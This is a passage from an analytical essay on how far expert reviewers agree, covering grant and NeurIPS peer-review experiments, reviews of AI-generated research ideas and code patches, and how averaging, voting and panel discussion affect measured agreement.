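For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon sent new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already ruled on, about half of which it had funded. The new reviews would have reversed roughly a quarter of the decisions, while coin tosses would have reversed half. The researchers found no sign that the NSF had picked biased reviewers. Qualified reviewers disagreed with one another, so whether a proposal was funded depended heavily on who happened to read it.

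*Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports almost no agreement between reviewers. The study recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no closer together than two ratings of different applications. The reviewers also differed in how they turned their comments into scores, so the same mix of strengths and weaknesses could get a good score from one reviewer and a poor one from another.

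All 25 applications had eventually won funding, though some only after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee object in *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (2021) that such a narrow range of good applications pushes reliability towards zero. As with the student stories, reliability falls when the items are closer in quality. The researchers tested this on real scores from the NIH and a second organisation. Reviewers agreed well across the full range of submissions, but the estimated reliability was often zero when the researchers kept only the best submissions.

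A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose shared quality follows a bell curve and has the same variance as the reviewers' individual departures from it, so that single-rater reliability is 0.50. Among the best fifth of applications, shared quality has only 22% of the variance it has among all applications, and reliability drops to 0.22 / 1.22 = 0.18, even though the reviewers judge just as well. With 25 applications and about three reviewers for each, about one study in ten would estimate a reliability of zero or less. The narrow range can therefore explain much of the gap between the two grant studies, but an estimate of zero would still require some bad luck or some real disagreement.

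The objection is a better reason to trust the reviewers than to trust the funding decisions, because an agency that can afford only a few grants has to choose among the applications near the top, where reviewers agree least. AI developers may have the same difficulty choosing among a model's stories once the model is good enough that all of them are decent.

### Ideas without results

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) measured agreement about untested research ideas. They collected proposals for research on prompting language models, some written by researchers and some by a program built on a language model. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style. Seventy-nine researchers, 72 of whom had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals before, wrote 298 reviews, spending an average of 32 minutes on each. Every idea had two to four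 reviewers, and the review form defined each point on its 10-point scales.

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers at random into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with these picks 56.1% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. For comparison, the paper reports 66.0% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for about 1,200 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024.

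The 66.0% appears to come from a different calculation than the other two figures, although Si and colleagues present all three as results on the same measure. In the NeurIPS data, one committee accepted 195 papers, and the other accepted 99 of those (50.8%). The first committee rejected 569 papers, not counting withdrawn ones, and the other rejected 462 of those (81.2%). The average of the two percentages is 66.0%. That figure would describe the final decisions of whole committees on all papers, including borderline ones, whereas the 56.1% describes half-panels of one or two people judging only the extremes. Whole committees should agree more than half-panels, but borderline papers should lower their agreement, so the gap between the two figures is hard to interpret.

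The comparison with ICLR is closer. If scores follow a bell curve, and the second half agrees whenever it puts an idea on the same side of the median as the first, then 71.9% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between the halves and 56.1% to about 0.12. The published spread of the scores also suggests very low agreement about ideas. Averaging an idea's two or three overall scores reduced the spread almost as much as it would have if all the ideas had been equally good, which implies a single-rater reliability below 0.1. (These conversions are calculations from the published figures, not results of the study.)

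Si and colleagues think reviewers agreed less because they could not see experimental results. That is plausible, but the similarity of the ideas may also have lowered agreement, since all of them concerned prompting and shared one template and style. Another result from the study fits this second explanation. The researchers rewrote ICLR papers as proposals in the same format and asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet which proposal in each pair came from an accepted paper. It picked correctly 71.4% of the time, so a proposal can contain clues to how reviewers will judge the finished work. But these proposals were based on papers by researchers who already knew what had worked, and the model's training data may have included some of the papers.

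On the new ideas, the same model agreed with the reviewers only 53.3% of the time, and the other automated judges did worse. Disagreement among the reviewers does not explain scores this low, because even with a single-rater reliability of 0.1, a perfect predictor of shared quality would have matched the reviewers' average on roughly 73% of the top and bottom ideas.

Reviewers who disagree about single ideas can still show a difference between two groups of ideas, because the differences between reviewers average out over a hundred reviews. The reviewers gave the program's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a difference too large to be explained by chance. A laboratory could use such reviews to find out which of two models produces better ideas on average, but they would be a poor guide to which single idea to pursue.

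### Two committees for the same paper

In both NeurIPS experiments, the organisers chose about 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two committees. Each committee had its own reviewers and area chair, the senior researcher who recommends a decision. The table covers the papers that stayed in the experiments long enough to be counted. The kappas were calculated from the published counts.

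| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

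A disagreement rate of 23% and a turnover of half the accepted papers describe the same results. The first figure is low because most submissions are rejected and the committees agreed about most of the rejections. An author can use it to estimate the chance that a second committee would have decided differently. The second figure is more useful to someone reading the list of accepted papers, since about half the list would change if the conference repeated its review. The NSF experiment had a similar rate of reversals, roughly a quarter, but the NSF had funded half the proposals, so kappa would be about 0.50.

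Committees agreed least about which papers deserved talks or special mention. In 2021, two committees considered each paper. One set of committees chose 29 papers in total for these honors and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If the conference had also accepted every rejected paper that an area chair marked as a near miss, turnover would have fallen from 50.6% to 42.7%. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore warn that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. Some of the disagreement about the top papers may have arisen because area chairs considered how many people a talk would interest as well as the paper's quality.

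The organisers then showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers with split decisions, and received comments on 99. In 48% of the responses, the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondents stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. All three causes of disagreement appear in their explanations. Some committees had been in a more generous mood about a borderline paper. Others disagreed about how much a contribution was worth. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or an earlier paper with much the same result, and the other had missed it.

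These explanations came from people who had a decision to defend, and both committees responded for only 18 papers, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. A separate survey of the conference's authors is better evidence that knowing a paper well would not alone settle disagreements about its quality. Co-authors know their own papers far better than any reviewer does, yet when they ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

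### How much of a score reviewers share

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference, fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores from that year. The model separates the quality that reviewers agree a paper has from how harshly each reviewer scores. It combines a reviewer's lasting taste and random noise into one reviewer-specific part, because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

The estimated variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for the reviewer-specific part. Without severity, shared quality makes up 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50 of the variance in one reviewer's scores. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that half of a typical score is subjective, but that half includes noise and missing expertise as well as taste.

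They regard the 0.50 as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees, but the 0.50 describes single reviewers, while the 0.55 compares averages of at least three. The rest of this paragraph is a calculation from their figures, not one of their results. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single-rater reliability of 0.50 implies a correlation of 0.75 between the averages of two three-person committees. The observed 0.55 has a standard error of 0.065, which puts it about three standard errors below 0.75. Applied in reverse, the formula gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.29 for a correlation of 0.55.

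The acceptance decisions also support the lower figure. Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and half of the variance subjective, and found that a second committee would be expected to accept 61% to 63% of the papers the first accepted. In the real 2014 experiment, the second committee accepted about half. They point out that the 2014 sample was small enough for chance to explain the gap, but the overlap was again about half in 2021, with five times as many papers. A correlation of 0.55 between committee averages predicts an overlap of about 51% at the 2014 acceptance rate, if scores follow a bell curve.

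Discussion within committees could explain why the model's estimate is too high. NeurIPS reviewers read one another's reviews and can change their scores before the final decision. If this brings three reviewers' scores closer together, the model's estimate of shared quality rises. A second committee that never heard the discussion may settle on a different view. If this explanation is right, about 0.34 of the 1.28 would come from the committee rather than the paper.

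The timing casts some doubt on it. Cortes and Lawrence refer to an account of their model dated 2 August 2014, two days before authors could begin to respond to reviews. If the published variances come from that early fit, most of the discussion had not yet happened. The two committees' scores also grew more alike during the 2014 discussion period, after late reviews had made them less alike, though both changes were small enough to be chance. In 2021, the correlation between committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion barely changed how closely the committees agreed. Reviewers may still have converged within each committee, because the average score stays the same if three reviewers all move to it.

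Reviewers of the same paper may also have resembled one another from the start. In 2014, the organisers divided the area chairs by hand and the reviewers at random, and each committee then assigned its own reviewers to each paper, so one might have chosen mostly theorists and the other mostly people who run experiments. In 2021, the organisers assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to a paper and then split them at random, which should have prevented this. The initial scores from 2021 are therefore the best basis for estimating single-rater reliability. With three reviewers in each committee, a correlation of 0.575 implies a reliability of 0.31.

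With a reliability of about 0.3, the highest correlation a program can be expected to reach with one reviewer's score is √0.3 = 0.55. For the average of three reviewers, the limit is about 0.75. If half of each score were shared, as the 2014 model suggests, these limits would be 0.71 and 0.87, and the same program would seem to have much more room to improve.

### Scores and later citations

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give an example: if committees accepted papers based on how many references they list, their decisions would be consistent but useless. To check whether the reviewers had picked the right papers, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result.

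Among the 414 accepted papers, average review scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that the researchers could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The researchers conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

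The narrow-range objection applies here too. The conference chose papers largely by their scores, so the scores of accepted papers vary less, which weakens any correlation with citations. Noise in the scores weakens it further. The reviewers may therefore have known more about the accepted papers than a correlation of 0.05 suggests, although the rejected papers show that they didn't know a great deal.

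Citations also measure influence, which the main score was not meant to cover. Reviewers answered a separate question about whether a paper could have a major impact, and their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations among accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. If so, a model trained to predict citations might partly learn to recognise clear writing, which is a problem for using citations as a reward target.

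### Management editors and journal rankings

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) appears to show that a small language model judges research ideas much better than the people who run the journals. The study used a language model to condense each of 120 recent articles in management research into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, which gave the research question and its theoretical background but not the results, the authors or the journal. The task was to sort the pitches into four tiers, from exceptional to limited.

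The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Each rated eight pitches, so each pitch had about three ratings. On average, the experts chose the correct tier out of four 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A majority vote was right 41.6% of the time on the 89 pitches where one tier received the most votes. The other 31 pitches ended in ties, which are common when three people choose among four options.

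The experts agreed on the exact tier only slightly more often than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047. On the same ratings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.307 when it counted neighbouring tiers as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. The experts partly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. The labels "Top", "Top-", "Good" and "Fair" may have encouraged this, because two editors who thought equally well of an idea could easily call it "Good" and "Top-".

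Experience made little difference. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which experts would be right. A panel of 174 junior researchers scored 31.7% individually and 40.8% by majority vote, but the majority vote drew on about 21 votes per pitch. With panels as small as the experts', it would have averaged 36.1%.

Gong and colleagues then trained four language models on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with its tier. The best, the small model Qwen3-4B, chose the correct tier for 59.2% of the 120 pitches. Eleven leading general-purpose models from early 2026 averaged 31.1% without this training. The experts' 41.6% leaves out ties, so it isn't quite comparable with these figures. But two of the trained models working together scored 62.9% on the 89 pitches without ties, so the ties don't explain the trained models' lead over the experts.

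The answer key explains more of the experts' errors. The "correct" tier of a pitch is the rank of the journal that published the article, and members of the research team ranked the journals themselves. No one established how good each idea was. An ordinary idea can reach a top journal because the study was excellent, and a good idea can end up in a minor one because of a weak study or bad luck in review. The experts couldn't see the results or the quality of the work. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that journal tier is only a proxy for quality and that even a perfect judge of ideas would often get the tier wrong.

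They also argue that this noise affects all the models equally, which keeps comparisons between models fair. That argument doesn't extend to the comparison with the experts, because pure luck would affect people and models alike, but regular patterns in what journals publish favour a model trained on them. *Strategic Management Journal* is in the top tier, *Leadership Quarterly* in the third and *Journal of Personnel Psychology* in the lowest. A model trained on thousands of labelled pitches can learn that a pitch about leadership probably belongs in the third tier, whether or not the idea is good. The experts received no labelled examples, and an editor who judges a leadership idea on its merits gets no credit for calling it exceptional.

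Gong and colleagues doubt that the models rely on such clues, because the untrained models scored near chance even though they had probably encountered text about journal rankings. But an untrained model might be unable to link topics to tiers in these particular journals, and training would teach it to do so. The researchers also found that general-purpose models, when prompted to consider journal rankings, matched pitches to journals by topic and style, so the pitches evidently do contain such clues.

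Two further results suggest that the trained models learned something specific to management journals. First, the models' average accuracy fell to between 32% and 38% when the researchers tested them on seven other social sciences. Second, of the 89 pitches, the pair of models got 56 right and the experts 37, and both were right on 24, when about 23 would be expected if the two sets of correct answers were unrelated. If both had been picking up the same quality in the ideas, they should have been right together more often, though a modest connection could have gone unnoticed with only 89 pitches.

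The study therefore gives good evidence that a model can learn to predict where management research will appear. It gives much weaker evidence that the model has better taste than the editors, or that expertise doesn't help people judge ideas, because the experts' accuracy measures how well they guessed a journal's rank from a short summary. The experts may also have worked quickly, as half of them finished all eight pitches in about 15 minutes or less. A fairer test would use pitches on the same topic from journals of different rank, so that neither the experts nor the model could use the topic to guess the rank.

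A laboratory that wants the editors' judgement of ideas would have to collect it from editors, and from more of them per pitch. If we treat the alpha of 0.307 as the reliability of a single rater, the average of three editors has a reliability of 0.57, and reaching 0.80 would take about nine editors per pitch.

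## How far programmers agree in code review

Programmers usually read each other's code changes, and they can also run a change before judging it, which isn't possible with an untested research idea. They agree well on whether a change contains a particular problem when someone has already identified that problem, but much less on how good the code is or whether to merge it (add it to the project's main version).

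### Whether a comment identifies a real problem

In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) test programs that write code reviews. They collected 1,000 changes from popular Python projects, and half of the changes contained problems that human reviewers had raised. To check their scoring method, they had three experts and three automated judges read 100 reviews and mark which of the known problems each review identified. Kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 across all pairs of the six, human and automated, and the highest value was between two language models.

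These experts only had to decide whether a comment described a problem on a list. They did not judge whether the problem was real, and a review that found a genuine bug nobody had noticed would get no credit for it. Compiling the list was harder. A language model extracted the problems from the original discussions, and pairs of graduate students with development experience checked the results. Their kappa was 0.66, even though the researchers had already discarded changes on which the model gave inconsistent answers. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.87 for a similar check by developers. That study also filtered out inconsistent cases first, so neither figure is strong evidence of how far raters agree on unclear cases.

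Agreement fell when Zeng and colleagues asked a broader question. Three experts chose the better review in each of 1,000 pairs, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.63. If chance agreement is near 50%, they agreed on about 78% to 81% of pairs. An automated judge that preferred the review that identified more known problems and had fewer false alarms reached kappas of 0.53 to 0.62 with the experts. The same language model had lower kappas, 0.31 to 0.45, when it gave each review an overall score from 1 to 10.

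In *LAURA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four developers compared machine-written comments with those of human reviewers on the same code. They first rated the comments on 32 code changes together and discussed their criteria, then rated the next 96 independently and reached an alpha of 0.80. The joint practice and the choice of categories probably both raised agreement. If a comment contained no errors but raised a different issue from the human reviewer's, the developers marked it "uncertain", because they couldn't know what each of the 1,807 projects in the dataset required. The published percentages imply that 57% of the best system's comments fell into this category. The developers may therefore have often agreed only that they couldn't judge a comment without knowing the project.

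### How good the code is

Programmers can disagree about code quality almost as much as if they had rated it at random. For *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) asked 390 programmers to rate the readability of 120 short Java programs written by ChatGPT. Agreement (alpha) was 0.14 overall, rising from 0.04 among beginners to 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones. Inexperience may therefore explain some of the disagreement, but even the advanced programmers agreed very little. If we treat 0.14 as the reliability of a single rater, a panel would need 25 programmers to reach a reliability of 0.80.

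As with the grant applications, agreement may have been low partly because the items were so alike. One model wrote all the programs, none was longer than 50 lines, and the researchers kept only those that ran.

*Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found much higher agreement among Java developers with similar backgrounds, with coefficients of 0.78 for readability, 0.70 for conformity to style guides and 0.53 for the use of familiar patterns. It suggests that such agreement may be possible only within one company or among developers with similar views on coding. It also cites two earlier studies in which individual ratings correlated at about 0.5 with the average rating. With a large panel, that implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.25, which is closer to the 0.14 than to the 0.78.

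Programmers don't necessarily agree more when asked for a yes-or-no answer. In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability. A Study of Complexity Metrics* (2023), developers classified pieces of code as problematic or not. Average agreement was a little over 55%, not far above chance, and ranged from 49% to 67% across pieces of code. These developers were early in their careers, so experienced ones might agree more.

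Some benchmarks for coding agents (AI systems that write software) already include a quality score. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases 80% of an agent's score on tests and 20% on a language model's review of the code. It reports a kappa of 0.71 between the model and the majority vote of human annotators, which doesn't measure how far the annotators agree with each other. They were also judging whether a program broke explicit rules, such as a ban on certain libraries, rather than how good it was. For qualities such as readability, the researchers averaged the annotators' scores before comparing them with the model's, which hides any disagreement among the annotators.

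### Whether to merge a change

Open-source projects record how reviewers vote on real changes, usually called patches. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2020) studied 49,694 patches with several reviewers, from two OpenStack projects and two Qt projects. Reviewers can vote +1 or −1, and members of a project's core team can also vote +2 to approve a patch or −2 to block it. The researchers counted a patch as divided if the same version received both positive and negative votes. The column for +2 and −2 votes comes from adding up the researchers' published counts.

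| Project | Divided patches | Patches with both +2 and −2 | Average reviewers per undivided patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova (OpenStack) | 32% | 1.1% | 3.65 |
| Neutron (OpenStack) | 37% | 1.4% | 4.07 |
| QtBase (Qt) | 19% | 0.5% | 2.30 |
| Qt Creator (Qt) | 15% | 0.4% | 2.17 |

A patch with more reviewers has more chances to receive a dissenting vote, so OpenStack's reviewers don't necessarily disagree more than Qt's. If every reviewer independently voted against 10.6% of patches, two reviewers would divide on 19% of them and four on 36%, close to the rates for QtBase and Neutron. Real votes aren't independent, since reviewers can see earlier ones. In 70% of divided patches, the positive vote came first. Hirao and colleagues suggest that active reviewers may feel pressure to criticise a patch that is heading for approval, and that reviewers may stay out of a discussion once someone else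 has raised concerns.

A negative vote in code review also differs from one at a conference because it often asks for a revision, which the patch's author can submit. When positive and negative votes were equally strong, projects eventually merged 71% of the patches on average.

Reviewers can also disagree about merging a patch without disagreeing about its code. In one Qt review, a core reviewer approved a patch and another blocked it because it didn't do enough. They argued about its scope for five days without agreeing, and the author abandoned the patch a month later and never submitted another to that project. When authors abandoned patches that had both approving (+2) and blocking (−2) votes, the reasons often lay outside the code, such as release schedules or someone else's solution to the same problem. Four of the 20 most active reviewers were senior members in managerial roles who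 seemed to join reviews late to support high-priority patches. A project's merge record therefore reflects decisions about priorities and timing as well as judgements of quality, which matters if a laboratory uses it as training data.

### How often maintainers accept the same patch again

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tests how far maintainers, the developers who decide what a project merges, agree with a project's earlier decisions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to real software problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They didn't know which were which, though they may have recognised some.

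The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all had passed the automated tests. Most rejections seem to have been close calls. On average, they rated the patches as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher.

METR uses the 68% as a measured ceiling and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a corrected score of 50%. The models' automated test scores exceeded their acceptance rates by an average of 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 points after it. Even with the correction, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

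To see what the correction assumes, let *t* be the share of a model's patches that deserve merging. Let *h* be the chance that a maintainer accepts a deserving patch and *f* the chance that a maintainer accepts an undeserving one. Then

observed acceptance rate = t × h + (1 − t) × f

Dividing the observed acceptance rate by 68% gives the share of AI patches that deserve merging only if maintainers accept 68% of deserving AI patches, as they do with human ones, and reject all undeserving patches. If they accepted 10% of undeserving patches, an observed rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the model's patches deserved merging, not 50%.

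The 68% is a ceiling only for patches of the same quality as the human ones. Suppose half of the human patches are so clearly good that every maintainer accepts them, while the other half are borderline and are accepted 36% of the time. The average acceptance rate is 68%, but a model that wrote only clearly good patches would score 100%, which the correction would raise to 147%.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected score in the example between 43% and 63%. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its intervals. Its main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure, since even a baseline of 54% would leave an average gap of about 15 points between the tests and the maintainers. But the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

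The 68% can't be converted into a kappa for maintainers because the study included no human-written patches that the projects had rejected. It also doesn't show how often two maintainers agree today, because the two from scikit-learn reviewed different patches, and Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each. The corrected gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but the study can't separate pytest's standards from the strictness of its one maintainer.

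### Knowledge of a project's conventions

Some disagreement between programmers comes from not knowing how a particular project does things. In *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?*, Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio (2021) compared 27,736 OpenStack patches before and after review and found that the reviewed versions were more like patches the project had already accepted. A skilled programmer from outside the project might see no reason for some of these revisions, just as the four developers in *LAURA* couldn't tell whether a project would want many of the suggested changes.

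Lack of familiarity is unlikely to explain most of the rejections in METR's study, because the maintainers were reviewing patches to their own projects. That leaves two of the three explanations for disagreement, noise and lasting differences between maintainers, but the study's conditions may also have contributed. The patches were old, so the maintainers may have applied newer standards, and they worked without the automated checks they normally use. If standards had changed, maintainers should accept recent patches more often than older ones. A retest would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

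Learning the conventions also doesn't help when the project's members are divided about them. *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (2022) quotes an OpenStack reviewer who found a patch much more readable than the old code but still asked why it was necessary, because the community had "no consensus" on following the guideline behind it. Another reviewer who knew OpenStack better would have known about this disagreement but still couldn't have used that knowledge to settle it.

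### What tests can settle

A test can show whether code produces the required result in the cases it covers. Some of the AI patches in METR's study passed the tests but failed to fix the original problem or broke other code. Better tests could have caught many of these faults, so the difference between test results and maintainers' decisions isn't purely a matter of taste. The maintainers rejected other patches for poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards.

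Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one patch can be too strict for other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in the maintainers' projects. METR had the maintainers review a small number of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. However, METR didn't choose these patches at random, so the true rate could be higher.

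OpenStack and Qt automatically check patches against their style guides before reviewers see them, so reviewers don't have to agree on whether a patch follows those rules. But someone still has to choose the rules, and a style guide could not have settled the two Qt reviewers' disagreement about how much their patch should do.

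## What a panel of experts adds and what it hides

Laboratories usually deal with disagreement by asking more experts and combining their answers, whether by averaging scores, counting votes or having the experts talk until they agree. These methods can reduce noise or make up for what individual raters don't know. They don't remove lasting differences of taste, but the data that the laboratory keeps may no longer show them.

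### Averaging scores

One editor's bad day rarely coincides with another's, so averaging cancels much of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula describes the gain, but it assumes that the editors' personal departures from the shared judgement are unrelated. Editors who trained together may all overrate the same kind of story. If the departures of any two editors correlate at *c*, the average of *k* editors is only as precise as the average of

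k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

editors who depart independently. With a correlation of 0.3, twelve editors are worth 2.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth only 3.3.

An average also depends on how strongly the raters feel, which a vote ignores. Suppose 60% of editors give an experimental story 9 out of 10 and the other 40% give it 3, while everyone gives a conventional story 7. The experimental story averages 6.6 and loses, yet it would win a vote by 60% to 40%. Both calculations are correct, so the laboratory has to decide whether strong dislike should count for more than mild preference. It makes that decision when it chooses between averaging and voting, even if nobody discusses it.

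### Majority vote and the jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. The chance that at least three of five judges are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

The majority vote of the five judges is right 68% of the time. With 25 judges it would be right 85% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. The theorem also implies that if each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority vote of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more judges makes it less accurate.

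Experts' judgments are often not independent. Suppose five editors learned the same rule of thumb from the same teacher. On half of all pairs they all follow the rule, which is right 60% of the time. On the other half they judge independently, each also with 60% accuracy. Their majority vote is then right 64% of the time, and no panel of such editors, however large, can exceed 80%.

The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists. Some questions about a story do have one, such as whether it copies its plot from a folk tale. But if two editors disagree only because they value different things, there is no fact to be right about, so neither can be right 60% of the time. Defining the right answer as whatever most editors prefer doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the majority of the whole pool right by definition.

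### Two camps

Suppose 60% of the editors in a large pool always favour strong dialogue, while the other 40% always favour unresolved conflict. A laboratory shows two stories, each with only one of these qualities, to a panel of five editors drawn at random from the pool. A majority of the panel will choose the dialogue story 68% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as Condorcet's, but here 68% is the chance that the panel sides with the larger group, rather than the chance that it is right.

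| Editors on the panel | Chance that the vote follows the larger camp | Standard error of the measured split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49 points |
| 5 | 68% | 22 points |
| 25 | 85% | 10 points |
| 101 | 98% | 5 points |

The larger panels measure the split more precisely but don't reduce it. Whatever the panel's size, 40% of the pool would reject a verdict for the dialogue story, and a record of only the winner would leave out that disagreement.

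The panel's verdict also depends on where the laboratory recruits. If a second laboratory recruited from a pool with the opposite proportions, its panel of 101 editors would choose the other story 98% of the time. Each laboratory could repeat its study with new editors from its own pool, get the same answer as before and conclude that its result was reliable.

The systematic review *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funder whose second phase of review included patients and other stakeholders as well as scientists. Of the 25 proposals with the best scores after that phase, only 13 had been in the top 25 after the first. The second scores also followed discussion, and the study had no comparison group, so the additional reviewers may not explain all 12 changes.

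### Discussion until the panel agrees

Unlike averaging or voting, discussion lets a reviewer who has found a faulty proof tell others who lacked the expertise to spot it. But reviewers may also change their scores because a colleague sounds confident or the chair seems unhappy. Agreement within the panel rises in both cases. Giving the same work to several panels is one way to distinguish them. If discussion mainly brings out facts about the work, the panels' scores should tend to move closer together.

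Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, made this comparison with 42 experienced reviewers in four panels. The study appears to use the same simulated NIH review as the 2018 paper that found almost no agreement between reviewers, so it is not independent evidence of low agreement. In each panel, three reviewers first scored an application alone. The whole panel then discussed each application that ranked in the top half, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members scored it last. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha at each stage.

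| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion brought the scores within each panel much closer together but did not bring different panels' scores closer to one another. Before discussion, one application had an average score of 3.0 in each of two panels, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers then each announced a score of 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" for such a good score, and all three reviewers changed their scores to 5. That panel's final average was 5.0, while the other's was 3.0.

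The rules of the meeting explain some of the agreement. The other panel members are expected to score within the range that the three reviewers announce, and to speak up if they don't. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the panellists' scores as anchored to the announced ones. Twelve scores from such a meeting therefore contain much less information than twelve independent scores.

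The evidence that discussion fails to make panels agree with each other is stronger than the evidence that it makes them disagree more. The finding of greater disagreement rests on 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, for which the range between the panels' average scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points. Chance alone would produce such a change about one time in 20. In a Finnish experiment that Pier and colleagues cite, two randomly formed panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely changed the agreement between committees.

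Panel discussion sometimes changes little. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers in the European Union's Marie Curie research programme were already in good agreement before their consensus meetings, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal is good, reviewers can give similar scores without agreeing on which is best.

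A laboratory that wants its editors to share what they know should collect their scores before any discussion and again afterwards, with a reason for each change. It can then separate changes based on new information, such as learning that the plot was borrowed, from changes made because the other editors seemed sure, which add no evidence about the story.

### Calibration training

Training can teach raters to use a scale the same way. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had 75 professors of public health score short descriptions of proposals. Those who first watched a brief training video agreed more with one another, gave more accurate scores and spent longer reading the criteria than those who did not. The video helped experienced reviewers as well as novices.

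In this task, "accurate" meant the score matched the value the scale assigned to such a description, so each description had a right answer. The study is good evidence that training reduces misunderstandings about what a 3 or a 7 means, which matters when a laboratory compares raw scores or applies a cut-off. Such training would not settle a disagreement between two editors who use the scale identically but prefer different stories.

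Training that teaches raters what to value, and not only how to use the scale, can also raise agreement by replacing several tastes with one. This may have happened with the trained coders of teachers' messages.

Another approach is to leave the raters alone and adjust the ranking. In *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues developed a method for the Swiss National Science Foundation that aims to reduce bias and account for uncertainty in panel members' scores. Reviewers agree least near the funding line, and reporting uncertainty there is more honest than treating a tiny difference in averages as real. But the uncertainty can come from noise or from a division between camps of reviewers.

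### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

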